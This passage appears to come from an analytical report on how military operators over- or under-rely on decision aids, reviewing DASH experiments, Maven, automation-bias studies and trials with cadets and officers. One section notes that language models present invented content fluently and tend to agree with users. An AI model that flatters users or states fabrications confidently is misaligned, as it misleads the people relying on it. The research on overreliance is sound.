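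The third experiment, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as how to protect a drifting navy ship or move aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

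People and software got the same problems and the same briefing of about 20 pages, but other conditions favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Weather, which had caused problems for the software in the second experiment, came in only through events the organisers announced manually.

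The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. Picking the best tool after seeing the results favors the software, since some of its lead may be luck, and the best human team presumably also did better than 48%. More fundamentally, the 97% figure describes the software's proposals, not the decisions of a crew that had them. Measuring the harm from underuse would require an experiment that compares crews that use a tool with crews that have it and ignore it.

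Evidence on workload is even thinner. Air Force researchers collected workload data in the second experiment, but the official account gives no figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports that, after an experiment in 2026, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said a well-designed team can free an operator's cognitive resources. It gives no workload figures either.

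### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about labour saved concerns Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but Probasco compares staff numbers at similar performance, not time.

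The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI. The corps achieved its result in exercises, some with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war, and satellites and networks improved in the two decades between them. Maven also gives soldiers direct access to satellite images and passes requests for approval along digitally, so a good part of the saving may come from faster paperwork rather than from software that recognises targets. Probasco's study is about how the Army built the system. It draws on interviews, media reports, contracting records and a visit to one exercise, and includes no measurements of speed or error to accompany the claim. Flawed counting is unlikely to account for all of a 99% saving in staff, so Maven very likely does save a lot of labour, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is too unreliable to use in staffing plans.

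The ratio also doesn't show whether a small cell makes more mistakes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, a tenfold increase, but that count doesn't show how many of the strikes were correct.

### When faster is better

A faster method changes the outcome when it meets a deadline that the slower one misses. In the 90-second example, identifying the track in 60 seconds saves the ship, while 70 seconds is too late. Cutting the time further, to 20 seconds, helps only if the crew uses the 40 seconds saved, for example to make a second check or reach a better firing position. A crew that simply fires 40 seconds sooner gains little against a single missile and gives up its chance to learn that the track was an airliner.

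In other cases, speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to another. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Suppose the 13 steps together take two hours. If software cuts the drafting from 19 minutes to one, the whole process takes 15% less time.

Checking often becomes the new bottleneck. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer would need almost 17 hours to read each tool's solutions at ten seconds apiece, but can stop at the first sound one. If 70% are sound, that takes 1.4 checks on average, or just under three minutes at two minutes a check. Staff working by hand took a little over five minutes per plan, so the software's 400-fold speed advantage shrinks to slightly less than twofold if the staff's plans need no checking. If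 a check takes four minutes, the software is slower. Breaking Defense points out that the errors were subtle, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but review targets, with one reviewer per target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

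Supervising an aid can also use up the time that it saves. The air-defence aid in the earlier example flags 29 of 1,000 tracks on a quiet day and 206 in a raid. At 15 seconds a track, one operator would need more than four hours to check all 1,000 by hand. Checking only the flagged tracks takes about 7 minutes on the quiet day and 52 in the raid. The operator saves this time only by leaving the other tracks unchecked, and in the raid 10 of the 794 unflagged tracks are attackers. An operator ordered to use the aid and also verify every track must still check all 1,000 by hand, and must deal with the aid's alarms as well.

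## How operators learn to trust, ignore or stop checking an aid

An operator who mutes an alarm or stops checking an aid has usually learned to do so. Finding out whether the aid was right affects how operators treat it next time, but some results are much easier to discover than others. A crew that investigates an alarm and sees an airliner knows straight away that the alarm was false. If the aid misses a hostile drone that only takes photographs, the crew may never know. An operator who switches the aid off gets no further evidence about it, so they may still distrust it after the original fault has been fixed.

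### False alarms and the meaning of silence

The operator aboard *Stark* who muted the missile alarm had found that it went off too easily. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, describe this as the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to alarms more slowly as false alarms become more frequent, and may eventually ignore them. Some slowness is sensible, because checking is often worthwhile when 68% of alarms are false, as on the quiet day in the earlier example.

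In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two responses to an aid. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, since "reliance" usually has a wider meaning. Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on silence should depend on the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. On the quiet day, 32% of alarms are true and 99.95% of unflagged cases are harmless, so an ideal operator would rely on silence but doubt the alarms.

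Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether people treat the two separately. They had 32 students steer a cursor after a moving target while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were right on only 60% of trials. One of the imperfect aids caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

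Misses appeared to affect only how much students relied on the aid's silence. Students whose aid missed faults agreed with all its alarms, but they accepted its correct silences 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. False alarms affected responses to both alarms and silence. The aid that raised them never missed a fault, so its silence was completely trustworthy. But when it was silent and nothing was wrong, its users still steered worse than users of the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also worse at telling faults from normal readings, scoring 2.04 on signal detection theory's standard measure of this ability, compared with 2.61 for students whose aid missed faults and 3.03 for students with no aid.

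These conditions were extreme because half of all trials contained a fault and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects. However, eye tracking supports the researchers' explanation. Dixon and colleagues report that in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze to the raw readings and away from their other tasks.

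Later work found much the same pattern with an aid that made both kinds of error. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to search blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue before each grid. The error rate of the green "no threat" cue had no detectable effect on how students treated the red one. But when a quarter of the red cues were false, students ignored the green cues too, although 90% of those were correct. The researchers had made both kinds of error equally visible and told students the right answer every time, so the greater visibility of false alarms cannot fully explain the result. They suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so stop trusting an all-clear at any sign that the aid is unreliable.

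The students also underused the aid in general. Following every cue without looking at the grid would have given better results than they achieved.

Frequent false alarms can therefore deprive an air-defence crew of most of the aid's benefit. The crew responds late to alarms and goes back to searching tracks that the aid has correctly left unflagged. In the earlier example, checking all 1,000 tracks by hand took one operator more than four hours.

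### The same error from a person and from a machine

People may forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. They rated automated aids above human ones, but when they had to choose whose answers to use, they tended to prefer their own and were more likely to underuse an automated aid than a human one.

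The researchers' explanation was that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so an error that seems normal in a colleague makes a machine look broken. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), a follow-up with the same kind of slides, found that students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation also increased trust when it was unwarranted.

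Later research has supported both the high expectations and the sharp disappointment. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite the 2002 experiments as evidence that people regard automated systems as highly capable, and a 2015 paper as evidence that seeing an algorithm err can set off algorithm aversion. The same person can move from one attitude to the other. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, how obvious the error looks may also matter. Operators could lose more trust in a detector that labels a bare hillside a soldier than in one that confuses a soldier with a similar-looking bush, even if their error rates are the same.

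All of these participants were students who risked nothing by being wrong. Soldiers may be less willing to keep using an aid after it makes a mistake, because its errors can kill them, or more willing, because they cannot do without it. Experiments with military personnel provide more direct evidence.

### Long runs of correct output

Overuse can develop during routine use. In the classic demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The software sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants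 with the constant software caught far fewer of the missed faults than those whose software varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), an earlier report to the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes in detail a version of the experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, who practised the tasks for ten minutes. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The constant software caught 14 of them for half of its users and 9 for the other half, while the variable software alternated between these levels. People using the variable software were soon catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those using the constant software stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used the constant software improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those who had used the variable software.

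An operator who misses a fault isn't necessarily careless, because if software catches most faults, steering may be a better use of attention than watching gauges. But if people were dividing their attention this way, those whose software missed seven faults in every block should have watched much more closely than those whose software missed two, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that people settle on a habit early and don't revise it while the software's behavior stays the same.

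Later evidence has made it less clear that complacency requires a second task. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only job was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. A crew whose only task is watching the screen may therefore still fail to notice what the aid misses.

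### What the aid leaves out and what it gets wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested wrong instructions, which the 1992 and 1993 experiments did not include, as well as missing prompts. Eighty students flew a simple simulation with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

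Skitka writes in *Automation*, a fuller account for NASA, that students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Average number of events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
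| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 article, students with the aid did better over all 100 events. According to the abstract, students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Which group performed better therefore depends on how much harm each error does. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the group with the aid would fall slightly behind.

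These students underrated the aid but followed it anyway. By Skitka's count, its announcements and instructions were each right about 94% of the time, while the students put both figures at around 82%. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events it didn't announce (0.44).

Professional pilots made similar errors. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier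 simulator study, from 1992, in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine on its advice, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

Experience does not consistently protect operators from relying too much on an aid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice from software made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced followed it most. A 1998 study of pilots, by contrast, found that the more experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission.

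An operator can make such an error in at least two ways. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the operator never looks at the evidence that contradicts the aid, and strong automation bias when the operator sees that evidence but still defers to the aid. An operator can also look at a reading without taking it in. Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, which call for different responses because showing an operator a contradictory reading helps only if the operator is willing to believe it.

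### Why a better aid can make each remaining error harder to catch

Suppose an aid misses 10 of every 100 attackers. Its operators know this, watch closely and catch 8 of the 10, so 2 get through. A new version misses only 4, but operators have learned to trust it and catch just 1 of them, so 3 get through. The new version lets fewer attackers through than the old one only if operators catch more than half of those it misses.

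A very accurate aid also gives operators little chance to learn how it fails. If it mislabels one track in 50, an operator who handles 500 tracks a month sees about ten errors and may notice what they have in common. If it mislabels one in 1,000, the operator has a 61% chance of seeing no errors all month. A run of 500 correct labels doesn't show that the aid is that accurate, since an aid that mislabels six in 1,000 would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

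Developers find and fix an aid's obvious failures first, so the errors that remain are likely to be convincing ones, where the evidence that misled the aid would also mislead an operator.

These findings are not a reason for armed forces to prefer worse aids. Over all 100 events, Skitka's students did better with an imperfect aid than without one. But when a force estimates the gain from a better aid, it can't assume that its operators will check as much as before. It is unclear from the experiments how quickly checking declines as reliability rises. The 1992 experiment found no clear difference between software that caught 56% of faults and software that caught 87.5%, and good military aids should be well above that range.

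### Errors that read like correct answers

Language models weaken the feedback that this learning depends on. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. They also tend to agree with the user. An analyst who wrongly suggests that a building is a command post may get a well-written paragraph supporting the idea, with nothing in the wording to reveal the error. If the analyst never discovers the error, their trust in the model won't fall.

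Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 incidents from a public database of AI failures and found that the yearly number involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025. These cases made up a sustained share of all incidents, so the rise may reflect wider use of AI more than a growing tendency to trust it. The database includes only incidents that people noticed and reported.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three main experiments using short reasoning puzzles that each have an appealing wrong answer. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. They did not know that the researchers had set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the appealing wrong one on others, with a short explanation in either case.

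The first experiment had 359 participants at a university laboratory. Those with access to a chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was right and 32% of those on which it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who got more wrong answers from the chatbot.

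The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. A more reliable chatbot would cause this harm less often, but people would also have fewer chances to learn that it could be wrong.

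### Time pressure, workload, fatigue and accountability

Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people from the laboratory and online, gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit hurt people who worked alone, whose success rate fell from 47% to 33%. But it did not clearly make participants more willing to accept wrong advice. They followed 72% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot under the time limit and 75% without it.

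A pooled analysis of the experiments gives a different impression. When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time overall. Under the time limit this fell to 6%, while the share who rejected the answer but still failed rose from 7% to 14%. Time pressure also raised the odds that people would adopt the wrong answer rather than correct it, but the size of this effect is very uncertain (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). Time pressure seems to do harm at least partly by leaving people who doubt the advice too little time to find a better answer. An air-defence operator who doubts a "hostile" label but has no time to finish a radio check faces the same difficulty.

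A heavy workload can make both underuse and overuse more harmful. Busy operators who trust the aid have a reason to look elsewhere, as the participants in the 1993 experiment did. If they distrust it, every extra look at the raw data worsens their performance on other tasks, as happened when Dixon's students kept watching the gauge. An aid does not necessarily make the job feel easier. Skitka's students found the simulation equally difficult with and without one.

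The effect of fatigue is harder to judge because none of these experiments compared rested operators with tired ones. Tiredness alone cannot explain the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found, since people with the variable software worked just as long and stayed alert. A tired operator might save effort by accepting whatever the aid recommends or by leaving a troublesome alarm unanswered. The choice probably depends on what the operator has already learned about the aid.

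Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making professional pilots answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

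What an armed force holds operators accountable for presumably also affects how they use an aid. If it investigates every wrongful engagement but never a late one, operators have more reason to doubt "hostile" labels than "friendly" ones. Investigators should be cautious about operators' memories. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an operator may sincerely report a check that never took place.

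In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students either worked alone or shared responsibility with a partner, and pairs did no better than individuals. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair had arithmetic to do as well as monitoring, much as a real crew member has other duties.

Quick feedback combined with a reward had a clearer effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online, and some of them earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were correct. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of its right ones. The experiment did not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Even with both, people solved only 46% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong. Without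 the chatbot, people with the same bonus and feedback solved 64% of a set of puzzles.

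## Which error soldiers make more often: the experiments

Most experiments on automation bias have used students, pilots or online volunteers, and few have involved a decision to fire. Seven newer studies put people in military roles or ask officers about military AI, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people abandoned their own judgement because a machine disagreed, while in others they trusted a machine less than a person or ignored it. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things as errors.

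### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden.

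After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They switched slightly more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. With AI advice, those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

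The best-known result comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who scored each person from 0 to 1 on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for middling scores and fell to 16% for the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to doubt it.

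The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain. The published coefficients imply that the 16% figure is the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At that score the model predicts about 19%, roughly the same as at the start of the curve. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so the decline is based on few people. The position of the peak is also uncertain. The raw switching rate peaked near the average score of about 0.22, while the model's peak is at about 0.42. Depending on which peak is right, a short course on AI might make an average recruit either more or less inclined to follow the aid.

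Switching also doesn't always indicate bias, since a person who switches to the right answer has used the aid well. Better evidence of calibration is that, among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose with their AI score, from about half to nearly 70%.

Even so, the task makes it hard to say how much anyone should have relied on the advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was also right only about half the time, so a participant who was guessing would have done no worse, on average, by following it.

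### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers reported that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%). The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias. They also concluded that both groups showed more algorithm aversion than automation bias, but this is much less well supported than the first conclusion.

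These percentages understate how often each error occurred when it was possible, because they are shares of all trials with AI advice in the easier rounds. For example, they count trials with right advice when measuring how often people followed wrong advice. The rates in the table exclude such trials, assuming that half the advice was right, as the random assignment implies.

| | Cadets | Public |
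|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The recalculated rates for wrong advice agree with the paper's own adjusted estimates, which use only trials with wrong advice. Those estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets still followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, but both rates are roughly twice the headline figures.

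The recalculated rates for right advice are too high to match the paper's description of them. A person can reject right advice only after first giving a wrong answer. If all 229 trials counted for cadets were rejections, the cadets must have started with a wrong answer in at least 89% of the trials with right advice. Yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count almost certainly includes people who gave the right answer, heard the adviser agree and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's first answer. But people who agreed with the aid showed neither aversion nor resistance, and they probably make up a large part of the count. The paper therefore does not establish that aversion was more common than bias, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

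A fair measure would use only the trials in which someone first disagreed with correct advice. The published counts allow a rough estimate if we assume participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. Cadets would then have disagreed with correct advice in about 59 trials and switched in 29, rejecting the advice about half the time. The public would have disagreed in about 382 trials and switched in 78, rejecting it about 80% of the time. By this estimate, cadets were better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

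That estimate is fragile because a small change in the split between right and wrong advice would move the cadets' figure of 29 considerably. The same method implies that the public followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, an odd result that suggests one of the assumptions is wrong. Researchers could settle the matter with a simple count from the original data.

It is also unclear why cadets resisted wrong advice better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but they had no untrained cadets for comparison. Cadets were also much better at the task, 72% of them were men (compared with 43% of the public group), and they attended one American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. The researchers argue that this three-year gap matters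 little because recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology. That argument is reasonable for people's first answers, but less so for their reactions when an "AI algorithm" contradicts them.

The cadets' advantage remained after statistical adjustment for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. None of these factors clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the results do not support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. However, a test for a straight-line relationship could miss a curve like the one in the first study. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

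Cadets switched 8.5% of the time for an adviser with extensive testing and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is a good habit, but it could not help here because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate.

The experiment also does not test errors of omission. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the results cannot show whether cadets would notice a threat the aid failed to report.

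### When the question is whether to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, made the consequences of error explicit, unlike a survey in which misidentifying an aircraft has no visible victim. It tested a replica of a decision aid used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property).

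Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A commenter on Schneier's post adds that the detail consisted of three points of source data, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

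This is the strongest evidence that soldiers can be warier of a machine than of a colleague. The sample is large, the participants are military personnel and the interface resembles one in real use. But a difference in how participants treat two sources doesn't show how often they make errors. Suppose officers approve 70% of strikes on an analyst's word and 60% on the aid's. If the aid is as accurate as the analyst, the ten-point gap is underuse. If the aid is less accurate, the gap may be justified. And if most of the proposed strikes are mistakes, officers are relying too much on both sources. Finding no automation bias in this comparison means that participants did not favour the machine over the person, but they may still have examined neither source closely enough.

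The elimination of the gap is ambiguous in the same way. Extra detail helps if it lets an officer tell good proposals from bad ones, but it could also make every proposal more persuasive.

Labels on a gunner's screen made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a test of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner who protected colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee clicked to shoot or let the clip run. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The people and objects were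 labelled correctly in some clips, wrongly in others, and not at all in the rest.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also note that their warning that labels might be wrong may have led some participants to ignore all of them. The first explanation better fits the set of clips in which people walked past with a phone or gun. Trainees were right well over 90% of the time on those clips, so labels could add little. In the other set, a person emerged from a cabin with a rifle or camera. The published coefficients, read as an ordinary logistic model, imply that in clear footage trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras.

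Correct labels could have improved on that considerably, but they produced no clear improvement. Perhaps the trainees mistook the camera for a weapon and disregarded the label, or perhaps they recognised the camera but thought the person's approach was hostile, so the label made no difference. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the shooting decisions alone don't show which is right. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

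### Deferring to a robot that disagrees at random

People sometimes defer to a machine even when the stakes are lethal. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians on uncertain visual evidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and when it disagreed at random, participants reversed their own identifications. Random disagreement contains no information about the target, so they had no good reason to change their minds.

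Participants trusted a physically present robot no more than one on a screen. Among the virtual robots, they trusted the most human-like version somewhat more than the least human-like.

Self-reports give a different impression. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following its advice blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not recognise it or want to admit it, so this is weak evidence about what they would do. Holbrook's robot also commented on who was an enemy, a question of fact. A soldier might reject a computer's moral advice and still accept its claim that a figure in the distance has a rifle.

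Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, also measured attitudes, surveying senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The study used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of invented options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, accuracy, degree of autonomy, regulation, civilian deaths and the number of soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

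| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.70 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.59 |
| Some human control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths affected trust most. The highest number of deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, nearly three times the difference in trust between the lowest and highest accuracy. International regulation increased trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or an ally also had the technology made no clear difference. Officers gave the same answer 87% of the time when a scenario was repeated.

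These results fit the Israeli finding that collateral damage makes people warier of AI, but they support it less than they seem to. Lushenko did not ask officers to rate human staff whose decisions killed as many civilians, so the fall in trust may reflect disapproval of the deaths more than distrust of machines. The officers also knew the death toll when they rated the AI, whereas a commander deciding on a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the AI itself.

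No one had to accept or reject a recommendation, either. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Consistently acting on that view would be algorithm aversion, but we cannot predict from the statement what the officer would do with a plausible recommendation and little time. Skitka's students, described earlier, underrated their aid but still followed its wrong instructions.

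### Why the results point in different directions

The studies differ in the comparison that each one makes, and this limits the errors that each can detect.

| Study | Comparison | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | A person's answers before and after advice | Changes of mind, for better or worse |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information from an aid or from human officers | Preference for one source |
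| Dobos and colleagues | Clips with right, wrong or no labels | Effect of labels on correct shooting decisions |
| Holbrook and colleagues | A person's answers before and after a random objection | Deference to a worthless objection |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of different AI systems | Conditions for stated trust |

The quality of the advice is probably the most neglected difference between the experiments. In the aircraft surveys, advice was right about half the time, and the Australian trainees saw wrong labels in as many scenarios as right ones. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random. This design is useful because it gives researchers plenty of wrong advice to study. But when there are only two possible answers, people lose nothing overall by ignoring an aid that is right half the time. Researchers can detect overuse in such an experiment but learn little about underuse, because there is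 no useful aid to neglect. The Australian trainees gave the labels about the right amount of weight.

How much people rely on advice also depends on what they can see for themselves. The Australian trainees had video of a person and an object, and they paid the labels little attention. Holbrook's participants had uncertain images and deferred to the robot. In the aircraft survey, people changed their answers more often when the features were harder to make out. Relying on advice makes sense when one's own evidence is poor, provided the advice is better than a guess. Targeting officers often have little evidence of their own, because they work from intelligence that other people or software have selected. In that respect they are closer to Holbrook's participants than to a gunner with a clear view.

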